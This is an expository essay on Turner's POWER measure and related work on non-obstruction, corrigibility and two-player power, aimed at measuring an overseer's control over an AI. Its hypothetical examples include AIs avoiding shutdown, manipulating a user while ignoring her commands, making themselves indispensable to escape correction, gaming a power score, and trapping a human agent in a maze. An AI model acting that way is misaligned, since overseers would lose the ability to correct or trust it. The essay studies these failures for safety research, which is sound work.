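# Using the POWER measure to quantify an overseer's control over an AI

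## What POWER measures and why one might compute it for an overseer

POWER is a formula that scores a situation by how well an ideally competent agent could do from there, averaged over many goals the agent might have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to collect numerical rewards. They wanted to formalize an old worry about capable machines. Resources and staying switched on will probably help such a machine achieve whatever goal it has, so machines with very different goals might all compete with people for control. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence.

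The formula may also be useful for measuring an overseer's control over an AI. Many plans for keeping advanced AI safe assume a principal, the person or group whom the AI is supposed to serve and who should be able to correct it. An AI is corrigible if it lets its principal correct, redirect or shut it down, and does not manipulate the principal. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) goes further and proposes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated principals to guide, correct and control them. Training an AI to do that, or checking that it does, requires a definition of "empower". POWER is an obvious candidate because it already defines power and has theorems about it, but it is much less clear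 whether it still works when the agent is a person.

### The model behind the formula

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of choices. The world is in one of a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and a transition function gives the probabilities of the possible next states, which depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. For someone who wants tea, for example, states with tea get high numbers. Because the reward function only assigns numbers to states, one can change the goal without changing how the world works.

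The discount rate, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can obtain from state $s$ when the reward function is $R$.

Optimal value captures how well an agent with one goal could do from one state. To get from there to power, Turner and colleagues take up a view from philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They average the optimal value over a goal distribution $D$, which assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions. The average has two defects as a measure. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, over which the agent has no control. It also tends to grow without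 limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Subtracting the present reward cures the first defect. The remaining weights add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by the inverse of that cures the second:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

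The weights now add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of the future rewards the agent could secure, on the same scale as a single reward.

### A dead end and a free choice

The simplest goal distribution draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A dead end is a state that the agent can never leave. If its reward is 0.6 and the discount rate is $\gamma = 0.9$, its optimal value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Subtracting the present reward leaves 5.4, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.6 again. The result equals the dead end's own reward at any discount rate. Since a uniform draw averages 1/2, the dead end has a POWER of 1/2.

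If the agent can instead choose between staying where it is for good and moving next door for good, the same arithmetic returns the larger of the two rewards. The chance that two uniform draws both fall below $x$ is $x^2$, so the larger one averages 2/3, which is the POWER of this choice. Turner and colleagues also work out an intermediate case, where the agent can stay put but the state next door always sends it back. The agent can then collect the neighboring reward only every other step, so the option to move is still worth something, but less than if the agent could stay there. POWER in this case is $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

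With $n$ lasting outcomes all one step away, the score is $n/(n+1)$. The second outcome adds 1/6, while the tenth adds less than 0.01. An overseer who went from a thousand such outcomes to ten would lose 99% of her options, but her score would fall only from 0.999 to 0.91, so an alarm based on the score could miss the loss.

These figures all assume the uniform distribution. If $D$ instead puts all its probability on one reward function, which gives 1 to the dead end and 0 to everything else, then the dead end has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and a state with two lasting outcomes but no path to the dead end has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues point this out. Similarly, a person whose only wish is to sit alone in a locked room has the maximum POWER once the door shuts.

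Tarsney (2025) proves in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that no complete ranking of situations that holds whatever the agent's goals are can do what the theory of instrumental convergence needs it to do. He assumes very little about how goals arise: no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of preferences is ruled out, and agents are not indifferent to everything. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and two situations. In the first situation, the agent may rule out one outcome and then gets one of the other three at random. In the second, it may raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, expects 1 from the first situation and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, expects 1/3 from the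 first and 1/2 from the second. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, nobody can say which situation agents will tend to choose. POWER always returns a number because somebody has already chosen $D$. For an overseer, choosing $D$ means deciding which of the things she might want will count, and how heavily.

### The theorems, and what Thorstad disputes

Turner and colleagues prove theorems about "most" reward functions, which they define by taking any reward function and considering every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose one action leads to a region whose possible futures include a relabelled copy of the futures available after another action. Then, under conditions that keep the two regions separate, at least as many shuffles make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. In environments with such symmetries, most reward functions therefore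 favour keeping options open. Modellers usually represent shutdown as a dead end, so agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid it. The proofs cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds, and Turner and colleagues warn that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that these results do not support a forecast of catastrophe. He argues that power in this sense is a good position from which to pursue one's goals, and an agent might want it in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting of states, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland. One could reply that a clever agent would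 see all those states as much alike, but then counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour in the original case either.

Thorstad's last objection is his most fundamental. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers makes robbery the better option, but that does not mean he could easily have been a robber. The theorems contain no model of training, so they cannot show which swaps a real training process is likely to produce. Turner conceded much of this in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, where he said that the paper by itself should not much change anyone's view of real-world risk. Tarsney is more sympathetic and finds some truth in the claim that agents with unknown goals tend to seek power. He expects the claim to be most informative about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power.

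Most of this dispute doesn't matter for measuring an overseer's control. A bank balance is a decent measure of what someone can buy, whether or not she is greedy. Even in the original paper, the option with more POWER isn't always the one that most goals favour. Turner and colleagues construct a small world in which one step leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the step towards the higher score is optimal for only a third of reward functions. On AXRP, Turner gives the example of a traveller who can teleport to every place on Earth but one. An upgrade that adds the last place would increase her power, but getting it would waste her time for nearly every destination.

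However, Dreamland shows a problem with the measure, which is that the score depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. With independent uniform rewards, a Dreamland of 99 connected states, each of which the agent can also stay in, has a POWER of 0.99, compared with 1/2 for the single shutdown state it replaced, even though nobody's control over anything important has changed. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a similar puzzle about the video game Pac-Man. If each way of losing leads to its own final screen, far-sighted agents tend to stay alive to reach the later ones, but if every game ends on the same screen, they no longer have that reason to stay alive. The modeller can fix this by choosing a $D$ that gives near-identical states near-identical rewards, which brings Dreamland's POWER back towards 1/2, but must then judge which differences matter to people.

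### Turning the measure round

Turner and colleagues compute the AI's POWER as a warning sign. The proposal here is to compute the principal's POWER instead, as something to protect.

An overseer's power has to be computed directly because it can't be inferred from the AI's power alone. Measuring only the AI and keeping its score low would be simpler. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), develops a similar method called attainable utility preservation, which penalises an AI for changing its own ability to achieve a range of goals. When Filan asked why the method tracks the AI's abilities and not the human's, Turner agreed that convenience was a large part of the answer, because the set of actions open to a human is hard to quantify. The AI's abilities are a fair proxy as long as people can direct the AI. But two agents can both have a lot of power,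 or both have very little. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could have any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the order. Conversely, an AI could wreck its overseer's prospects and then switch itself off, leaving both with very little power.

Turner and colleagues cite earlier work that gave some reason to try this. It used channel-capacity empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions can carry into later states. Artificial players that minimised a human's empowerment behaved like adversaries, and ones that maximised it were helpful. Applying POWER itself to the principal, however, changes four things.

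In a Markov decision process, everything outside the agent follows a fixed transition function. When an AI is also acting, what a principal can reach depends on how the AI would respond to her. For example, a shutdown button gives her power only if the AI would let it work. Her POWER score is therefore relative to a policy of the AI's, a complication that later work on two-player games addresses.

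POWER also assumes that the person acts optimally, which real people don't. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that everyone has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues give a starker example, with two rooms and an astronomical number of possible actions. In the left room, half the actions lead to one lasting outcome and half to another. The right room has three lasting outcomes, but two of them can each be reached only through a single action that nobody will ever find. If rewards are uniformly distributed, POWER is 3/4 in the right room and 2/3 in the left. For a person who knows only the outcomes she could plausibly discover, the left room is still worth 2/3 but the right room is worth only 1/2, so an AI that protected her POWER as defined would steer her into the wrong room. Turner and colleagues sketch a remedy that replaces the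 optimal policy with a function that returns, for each goal, the best policy the agent actually knows.

The formula also doesn't account for changes in what the principal wants, because it draws a reward function and holds it fixed while the agent acts. Tarsney likewise assumes that agents are certain their preferences will not change. If an AI persuaded its principal to want only the dead end and left her there, a score computed from her new goals would be a perfect 1. A score computed from her old goals would show that loss of options, but it would miss an AI that left every option open and talked her out of using them. The formula has no counterpart to Carey and Everitt's clause about inappropriate influence.

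Finally, the score may become a target. When POWER is used as a warning sign, an analyst computes it and nobody tries to raise it. But if developers train an AI to raise its principal's score, the AI can exploit any flaw in the formula. For example, it could raise the score by surrounding the principal with hundreds of doors to nearly identical rooms. Using the score only to check a finished AI carries less of this risk, unless developers keep only the AIs that pass.

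## 2020: comparing what people can achieve with the AI on and off

In November 2020 Turner himself applied the idea behind POWER to the overseer, in an online essay about why anyone should want an AI to be corrigible. He argued that corrigibility is mostly a means to non-obstruction, a simpler condition under which switching an AI on does not leave people less able to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be. The essay describes power as "the human's average ability to achieve goals from some distribution". But non-obstruction is assessed for each goal separately, without averaging, and it depends on how well a real person rather than an ideal agent would do at that goal.

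### Attainable utility

Turner sets the problem up as a two-player game. The person moves first and decides whether to switch the AI on, and play continues until the game reaches an outcome. A goal is a payoff function $P$, which gives each outcome a number. A human policy function, pol, determines the person's behaviour. It takes a goal and returns the plan she would follow if she had that goal. If $P$ is "paint the walls blue", then pol($P$) is the best plan she can come up with for painting the walls blue.

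Her attainable utility for $P$ is the payoff she can expect when she follows pol($P$) and the AI follows its own policy $\pi$. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals $S$ if

$$V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on}\mid\pi)\;\ge\;V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off}\mid\pi)\quad\text{for every } P\in S$$

For every goal in the set, she does at least as well with the AI on as with it off. Her plan depends on her goal, but the AI has a single policy that can't depend on it directly. So the AI can serve many different goals well only if it leaves her some influence over what happens.

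Turner pictures a landscape with goals laid out along a line and people's attainable utility for each goal plotted above it. With the AI off, he draws the landscape as nearly flat, because people can do moderately well at most things if they try. Switching on an AI whose only goal is making paperclips produces an enormous spike above "make paperclips" and almost nothing anywhere else. Turner expects most AIs that maximise a reward to produce similarly spiky landscapes, which leaves their designers very little room for error.

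### Donuts, dogs and pancakes

Turner's example has three outcomes. With the AI off, the person can choose donuts or dogs. With the AI on, the AI chooses between donuts, dogs and pancakes, and she can't get pancakes by herself. He gives no numbers, but suppose each outcome's payoff is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. With the AI off, she takes the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. If the AI always picks pancakes, or always picks donuts, she gets a single draw, which averages 1/2.

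Both AIs leave her worse off by 1/6 on average, but their effects on individual goals differ. The donut AI leaves her worse off whenever she prefers dogs, which is half the time, and never better off, since she could have had donuts anyway. The pancake AI leaves her worse off for two-thirds of goals, by 3/8 on average, and better off for the remaining third, by 1/4 on average. Turner remarks that the game is unfair to the AI because every choice open to it obstructs somebody. Once the AI is on, her preferences no longer affect the result.

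If the AI also has a move that hands the choice back to her with pancakes on the menu, and uses it, she takes the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. Whatever her goal, she does at least as well as she would with the AI off. An AI that asked her what she wanted and delivered it would do equally well. Turner describes a general version, in which the person announces a goal each turn and the AI takes the best action for that goal.

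### What a person would actually do

Suppose a person can stay where she is for good or go through a door and stay there for good. The AI then changes the lock to one of 1,000 possible codes without telling her which, and she gets one try. One of her possible policies is to type the right code, so an optimal agent still has a free choice between the two outcomes, and her POWER is 2/3 both before and after. But she doesn't know the code, so she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting in. If she tries the door whenever she prefers what lies behind it, her average attainable utility drops from 2/3 to about 0.5002, almost exactly the score of a dead end. Telling her the code would restore the 2/3 without changing her POWER, so of the two measures, only attainable utility credits an AI for informing people.

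Turner and colleagues sketch the same substitution as a remedy for POWER, and they show its effect in their two-room world, where the agent starts in a hall that leads to both rooms. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random from the hall scores 1/2. An agent that knows everything except the two undiscoverable actions takes the best of three outcomes and scores 3/4, and an optimal agent takes the best of five and scores 5/6. The scores differ only because of what the agent knows. Similarly, Turner points out that if people were vastly superintelligent, switching on a paperclip maximiser might hardly change what they could achieve.

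Nobody has a human policy function. Turner concedes this and says that non-obstruction is a tool for thinking about what people want from an AI, not a rule to program into one. One of his readers worried that somebody might use it as a rule anyway, with a model that overestimates people. Suppose a person's attainable utility is 0.5 with the AI off, and the AI rearranges her situation so that a flawless plan yields 0.9 and any slip yields 0. If the model assumes that she never slips, the AI passes easily, but if she in fact slips half the time, she ends up with 0.45. Turner answered that if people plan terribly, even an AI they can correct won't get them good outcomes. That is true, but the person in this example doesn't plan terribly, since she can reach 0.5 without the AI's help.

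### Every goal, or the average

Suppose a person has three possible goals and attains 0.5 on each with the AI off. With the AI on, she attains 1, 1 and 0. Her average rises from 0.5 to 0.67, but the AI completely prevents her from achieving the third goal. If that is her actual goal, the AI leaves her worse off despite the higher average.

The two standards are closely related, however, because non-obstruction amounts to requiring that a person's power not fall under any weighting of her goals. Turner notes that an AI that obstructs no goal in $S$ can't reduce her power under any distribution over $S$. The converse also holds, because if the AI obstructs a goal, such as the third one here, her power falls under the distribution that puts all its weight on that goal. In this example, the average falls whenever the third goal carries more than half the weight.

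An average also needs a common scale for different goals. Tripling all the payoffs for one goal doesn't change which plans serve it best, but it can change whether the average rises or falls. With the third goal's payoffs tripled, the attainments go from 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 to 1, 1 and 0, so the average falls from 0.83 to 0.67 instead of rising. Comparing each goal separately gives the same result as before.

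Tarsney's pair of situations, which easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents rank in opposite ways, is also a problem for an average. Suppose that a person can rule out one of the four outcomes with the AI off, and can raise the probability of one with it on. Switching the AI on then leaves her 1/6 worse off if she is easy to please and 1/6 better off if she is hard to please, so the sign of the average depends on which type has more weight. Tarsney also considers a measure that doesn't mention goals. For each set of outcomes, it takes the highest probability with which the agent can land in that set, then averages over all the sets. The two situations score exactly the same on this measure, although neither kind of person would be indifferent between them.

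Tarsney also has a ranking that avoids the problem, but it leaves many pairs of situations unranked. One situation gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery that the other offers, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. For a person who chooses optimally, this condition is equivalent to non-obstruction for every possible goal. She can't do worse at any goal if the AI leaves all her old lotteries available. If it removes even one, a geometric theorem that Tarsney uses in his proofs implies that, for some goal, the missing lottery is better than every lottery she has left.

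Tarsney admits that real options will rarely if ever line up this neatly, since most actions rule something out. An AI that did anything substantial would therefore obstruct some goal. Turner responds to this kind of worry by arguing that an irreversible action always makes some goal unachievable but need not obstruct most meaningful ones. That seems right, but it makes the choice of goals in $S$ very important.

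Even with a sensible $S$, a non-obstructive AI can't lower a person's attainable utility for any goal in $S$ below what it would be with the AI off, however much it helps with the others. The same reader gave a case where this does harm. Suppose a person doesn't yet know whether she wants $P$ or $Q$, and her current plan suits $Q$ very well and $P$ badly. An AI could tell her about a plan that is nearly as good for $Q$ and far better for $P$. She would surely want to know, but telling her lowers her attainable utility for $Q$, so a non-obstructive AI would have to keep quiet. Turner suggested allowing a small margin. If the AI only has to preserve 98% of what she could attain with it off, a drop from 0.5 to 0.49 is allowed, but a drop to 0 is not. This handles the likely cases, though somebody has to choose the margin.

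### Worse off than what?

Turner gives two cases where comparing the AI with "off" goes wrong. If a hostile AI is about to appear and kill everyone anyway, people can achieve almost nothing with the present AI off, so the present AI would count as non-obstructive even if it killed everyone itself. Conversely, a friendly AI would count as obstructive if switching it on happened to detonate a nuclear bomb through a freak chain of events. Turner accepts both results because the condition concerns what actually happens, not what the AI intends. He also suggests measuring attainable utility over a limited period, such as a year, before the next powerful AI changes the world. That makes the baseline more sensible but ignores any harm that arrives after the period ends.

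The baseline also changes during the game. Turner says the condition should strictly hold throughout, not only when the person first switches the AI on, but later in the game "off" has to mean shutting down an AI that has already been running. Carey and Everitt restate non-obstruction formally with shutdown as the baseline, and point out that an AI can pass by making itself indispensable. Suppose a person could attain 0.5 before the AI arrived, attains 0.3 with it running, and would attain 0.1 if she shut it down. The AI passes with shutdown as the baseline, though it would fail if the baseline were its never having existed. Carey and Everitt address this with a separate requirement, called caution, that shutting the AI down must not leave the person below a neutral level of expected utility.

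Turner had met a similar problem in his work on attainable utility preservation. On AXRP, Filan raised an example from a paper by Victoria Krakovna, in which a robot opens a door to leave the house and the wind is about to blow in and smash a vase. If the baseline is "do nothing from here on", the smashed vase becomes part of the baseline as soon as the door is open, so the robot has no reason to close the door. Turner said he didn't yet know a clean way to avoid this while keeping the benefits of a baseline that updates. He also pointed out that doing nothing is impossible in some environments, such as one where an agent is always moving forward along a branching path and every step rules something out.

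### Helping people without letting them correct it

An AI that obstructed no goal at all would not obstruct a torturer either. Turner therefore leaves goals like torture out of $S$, along with goals that every AI must fail, such as "nobody ever switches on an AI". Choosing $S$ thus takes the same kind of judgement as choosing the goal distribution for POWER. Turner thought it would probably be hard to build an AI that supports nearly every goal except the terrible ones, and at the time he worried more about accidents than about misuse.

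An AI can also have either non-obstruction or corrigibility without the other. Turner imagines an AI that makes people far more capable and leaves the future to them, but that nobody can modify. He thinks it would be odd to complain that this AI is incorrigible. He also imagines an AI that hides somewhere, replaces the little energy it uses and destroys itself once people have built a friendly AI. This AI doesn't obstruct anyone, even though nobody can correct it. Conversely, an AI that hurts one random person a day and otherwise does nothing is corrigible if it lets people switch it off. Some AI might also be willing to accept correction but act too fast for anyone to correct it in time. Turner still wants AIs that people can correct, because nobody can be confident in advance that a landscape is as good as it looks. He was already working on a separate formal measure of corrigibility.

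Carey and Everitt prove a tighter connection. They call an AI obedient if it is certain to shut down when told to, and a person vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect to do better with the AI off. They show that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change to her goals and behaviour that doesn't make her less vigilant. This is compatible with Turner's AI in hiding because their changes include giving her goals that make disobedience as bad for her as one likes, and a set $S$ of more ordinary goals might not include such goals.

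The paper's chatbot example shows why such goals matter, since an AI can guess a person's present wishes correctly and still give her no control over it. The chatbot manipulates its user, works out whether she really wants the conversation to end, and then does the opposite of what she tells it. It still shuts down whenever she would be better off without it. But if she simply wants it to obey her, she gets an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 from shutdown.

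### Manipulation

Turner counts an AI as manipulative if it steers a person towards some action regardless of what she wants. If she asks for help choosing shoes and would end up with blue ones whatever her taste, the AI has probably manipulated her. Non-obstruction detects this indirectly, because she would get shoes she doesn't like under most of the tastes she could have. Unlike POWER, it can also detect an AI that talks her out of her goal while leaving every option open. If pol models her as someone who can be persuaded to change her goal, her attainable utility for the original goal falls, but it also falls if she changes her mind because she heard a good argument.

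Stuart Armstrong had argued in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that an AI can't draw this line without working out what people value. He imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is deciding how to divide his fortune among his grandnephews and asks for the family photo albums. Putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top would clearly be manipulation. It is less clear whether the valet should coax the billionaire if he says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after a little coaxing. And if the billionaire wants help choosing a charity but has only vague ideas of what makes a good one, almost anything the valet tells him will shape what he comes to value. A list of forbidden techniques wouldn't help much against an AI that could convince anyone of anything in an hour's pleasant conversation. Armstrong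 concludes that one has to judge the outcome against what the person should have ended up valuing, and that an AI able to do this might as well pursue those values directly. He still sees a use for weaker forms of corrigibility along the way.

Turner agreed with the first part and thought that non-obstruction explains it. To keep her attainable utility from falling for each goal, an AI has to know which kinds of persuasion would exploit her, given her actual goal. He hoped, but did not show, that less knowledge would be enough, because an AI that empowers people might have little incentive to manipulate them, or might do only mild damage if it did. Attainable utility also depends only on where people end up, so a valet who tricks the billionaire into admitting what he values would get full credit.

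Paul Christiano, replying to Armstrong's essay, preferred to look at what the AI is trying to do. People could ask it what it wants from a conversation and follow up with related questions, and an AI with a hidden aim would have to keep up an elaborate set of lies. Wei Dai answered that a completely honest AI could still mislead people. If it overrated certain kinds of moral argument and explained them very well, its user could question it at length, find nothing wrong and come away with the wrong values.

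## 2021 to 2023: POWER in games with two players

The original POWER formula scores a state of the world, but when someone else is also acting, how well a player could do depends on the other player as well as the state. For example, the same chess position is worth far more against a beginner than against a grandmaster.

In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos proposed a replacement during a research project that Turner mentored. In a game where all players move once, simultaneously, a player's situation is what the other players will do. Stavrianos therefore holds the other players' strategies fixed, finds the best payoff the player could get for each goal they might have, and averages over those goals.

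Formally, each player first receives a type, which determines that player's goal and comes from a distribution that all the players know. They then choose actions simultaneously. A strategy gives a player's action, or a random mixture of actions, for each type. Write $\sigma$ for all the players' strategies together and $\sigma_{-i}$ for everyone's but player $i$'s. If $f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})$ is the payoff that player $i$ can expect from action $a_i$ when her type is $t_i$, then

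$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\right]$$

Stavrianos illustrates this with a team project. Someone whose teammates carry out every request has the most POWER the project allows, and someone whose teammates sabotage everything has the least. Most teams fall in between. Stavrianos pays particular attention to Nash equilibria, where every player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

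### When one player's gain is another's loss

The main theorem is about constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same number $c$. The proof is short. Let $u_i(\sigma)$ be the average payoff that player $i$ actually gets. Her best response pays at least as much as whatever she is doing now, so her POWER is at least $u_i(\sigma)$. Adding up over all the players gives

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma)\;\ge\;\sum_i u_i(\sigma)\;=\;c$$

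The two sides are equal exactly when nobody could do better by changing strategy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the coins match, the second wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing, so $c = 1$. At equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal odds. Either choice then wins half the time, so each player has a POWER of 1/2 and the total is 1. If both always show heads, the first player wins every round and has a POWER of 1. The second player wins nothing, but could win every round by switching to tails, so her POWER is also 1. The total is 2, even though only one player can win each round, because each player's POWER is what she could win if the other kept playing the same way.

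In this game a player's POWER depends only on how predictable the opponent is. Suppose a principal is trying to match an AI that shows heads 90% of the time. Her POWER is 0.9, whatever she does. If the AI learns to choose at random, her POWER drops to 0.5, although her two options and the rules haven't changed. A principal's score can therefore be high merely because the AI plays badly or predictably, and it will then fall as the AI improves.

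Stavrianos calls the general pattern power-scarcity. As players get better at taking their opportunities, they leave fewer mistakes for others to exploit, and the total tends to fall towards $c$. One reader disliked the implication that people collectively have more power when they all play worse, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. The shares would add up to 1, but when both players always show heads, each would get 1/2 even though one of them wins every round.

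A principal and her AI are rarely in total conflict, so the case where they have identical rewards matters too. Stavrianos suspected that if all the players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as if she could choose everyone's actions. This can't be true in general. Suppose two players each get 1 if both go left, 2 if both go right and 0 if they split up. If both are in the habit of going left, neither gains by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 1, but a player who could choose both actions would get 2. A principal whose AI shares her goals completely could therefore still have less POWER than if she chose the AI's actions as well as her own.

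### A human who learns first and an AI that learns second

Extending this to games with many moves is difficult because the original formula uses optimal values, and both players can be optimal at once only in equilibrium. A game can have several equilibria, with different values for the same player, so POWER would no longer be a single number. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) avoided this problem in *Instrumental convergence* by having the players learn in a fixed order.

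In Harris and Suo's setup, Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for a powerful AI. Both move around a grid, taking each step at the same time. Agent H learns first. For each of many randomly drawn reward functions, it finds the best policy in a world where Agent A moves at random. This represents a human alone in nature, before anyone has built the AI. Harris and Suo then freeze those policies, and Agent A, which has its own reward functions, finds its best policy against each of them. The two researchers justify this order by assuming that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that they would hardly seem to learn at all by comparison.

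Agent A's POWER is its average optimal value against the frozen Agent H, with the usual rescaling. Agent H's POWER is the average value that its old policies $\pi_H$ earn now that Agent A follows its new policies $\pi_A$:

$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V_H^{\pi_H}(s,\gamma\mid\pi_A)-R_H(s)\right]$$

The score no longer takes a maximum over what Agent H could do, so it is closer to Turner's attainable utility, with the human policy function of a person who never adapts to the AI. It can differ from Stavrianos's POWER by the full range of the scale. Suppose a person is trying to match pennies and gets a tiny bonus for winning with heads. Her best policy against an AI that plays at random is always to show heads. The AI then learns to show tails every time. Her POWER is now 0 by Harris and Suo's method, because she keeps losing, but 1 by Stavrianos's definition,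 because she could win every round by switching to tails.

### Results on the small grid

The first experiments used a three-by-three grid. The agents can pass through each other, and each can be in any of the nine cells, which gives 81 joint states. Each joint state has its own reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Harris and Suo computed both agents' POWER in every joint state, then the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the two agents' scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, and a negative correlation means states with high POWER for one agent tend to have low POWER for the other.

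When the two agents always had the same reward function, the correlation was exactly 1 because they received the same reward at every step. Agent H's POWER was 0.9139 when it stood in the center with Agent A, the AI, in a corner, and 0.9206 when they swapped places. It was slightly higher with the AI in the center because the AI had learned to make better use of that position.

When the two reward functions were independent, the correlation between the agents' POWER scores was about −0.5. Agent H had the most POWER when it was in the center and Agent A was in a corner, and it lost POWER as Agent A gained options. Agent A's own POWER hardly depended on where Agent H stood. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default", because the agents' goals were unrelated but their preferences about positions were opposed. They also tested a mixture in which the agents had identical rewards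 with some probability and independent rewards otherwise. The correlation between POWER scores rose to zero only when the correlation between rewards reached about 0.2, a threshold that depends on this way of mixing.

The correlation of −0.5 depends heavily on the choice of goals. Every joint state has its own reward, so nearly every goal that Agent H can have depends partly on where Agent A is, and each step Agent A takes changes the rewards available to Agent H. If each agent's rewards had depended only on its own position, neither could have affected the other on this grid, and the correlation would have been zero. The experiment therefore shows that agents with statistically independent goals can conflict when each agent's rewards also depend on what the other does. It doesn't show that independent goals are enough for conflict without that dependence. The experiment assumes the dependence,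 though it may well exist between people and a powerful AI.

The high scores with identical rewards also need careful interpretation, because they average over Agent H's possible goals, each paired with an Agent A trained for exactly that goal. A real principal has one AI, and it would be trained for a different goal from hers if she changed her mind or its designers had misjudged her. The average leaves out this case, which Turner's non-obstruction condition covers by holding the AI's policy fixed while the person's goal varies.

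### Results in the maze

The larger experiments used a seven-by-seven maze with 31 open cells and therefore 961 joint states, again with independent goals. Harris and Suo varied two things. One was the discount rate, which they set to 0.1 for short-sighted agents and 0.99 for far-sighted ones. The other was a rule forbidding the two agents from occupying the same cell, so that one could get in the other's way. They found these correlations between the two agents' POWER:

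| Agents | Overlap allowed | Overlap forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding overlap made short-sighted agents less opposed because both lost options when they stood next to each other, which gave them a shared reason to keep apart. In one pair of states, Agent H stays in the same place while Agent A is either beside it in a corridor or farther away at a junction. When overlap is allowed, Agent H has more POWER with Agent A in the corridor (0.680) than at the junction (0.653), because Agent A has fewer options in the corridor. When overlap is forbidden, Agent H has less POWER with Agent A in the corridor (0.640) than at the junction (0.651), because Agent A blocks the way.

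For far-sighted agents the rule had the opposite effect. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, and Agent A's POWER was highest when Agent H was inside and Agent A was close enough to shut it in. Agent H's POWER was much lower in those same cells. This pattern appeared fairly abruptly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9. Harris explained to a reader that Agent A valued being able to block Agent H, but that standing guard at the corridor's mouth would mean giving up options of its own, which it preferred to keep. This is encouraging for someone measuring an overseer's control, because Agent H's POWER was already low when Agent A was still two steps from being able to shut it in.

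In the maze with overlap allowed, far-sighted agents were less opposed than short-sighted ones, although Harris had suggested that far-sighted agents might compete. He based that suggestion on his experiments with a single agent, where far-sighted agents' POWER concentrated in a few central places. In the maze, the far-sighted agents became more opposed only when one could physically trap the other.

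Harris and Suo describe their setup as a model of the limit case, in which the AI learns so much faster than people that they never adapt to it. They don't think it is a good model of the period before that. Agent H never considers that an AI might exist, while Agent A knows Agent H's policy perfectly. Harris and Suo also call their conclusions anecdotal, since they reported only a handful of their hundreds of experiments. Early tests suggested that results depended fairly strongly on how Agent A behaves while Agent H is learning. The experiments are best read as early demonstrations in small worlds, and they don't seem to have been independently replicated. Gladstone AI, the company where Harris and Suo did the work, released the code as POWERplay, with a tool for reproducing any figure in the series, but rerunning the same code wouldn't test the choice of goals or the order of learning.

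### Why an AI's reward doesn't reveal its policy

Both definitions require knowing the AI's policy. Harris and Suo could calculate it from the AI's reward function. On his own website, Turner later added a warning about this kind of inference to the top of Stavrianos's post. The post treats reward functions as specifying goals, which Turner now calls "a misconception". In his view, reward changes an AI during training by strengthening whatever computations led to it. If engineers reward a robot for putting trash in a bin, they strengthen the habits that got the trash into the bin. The robot might come to care about tidy rooms or something else that went along with the reward in training, and it need not want reward at all. Turner has since said he finds reward-seeking AI more likely than he did in 2022, but he still holds that a reward function does not describe a trained system's goals.

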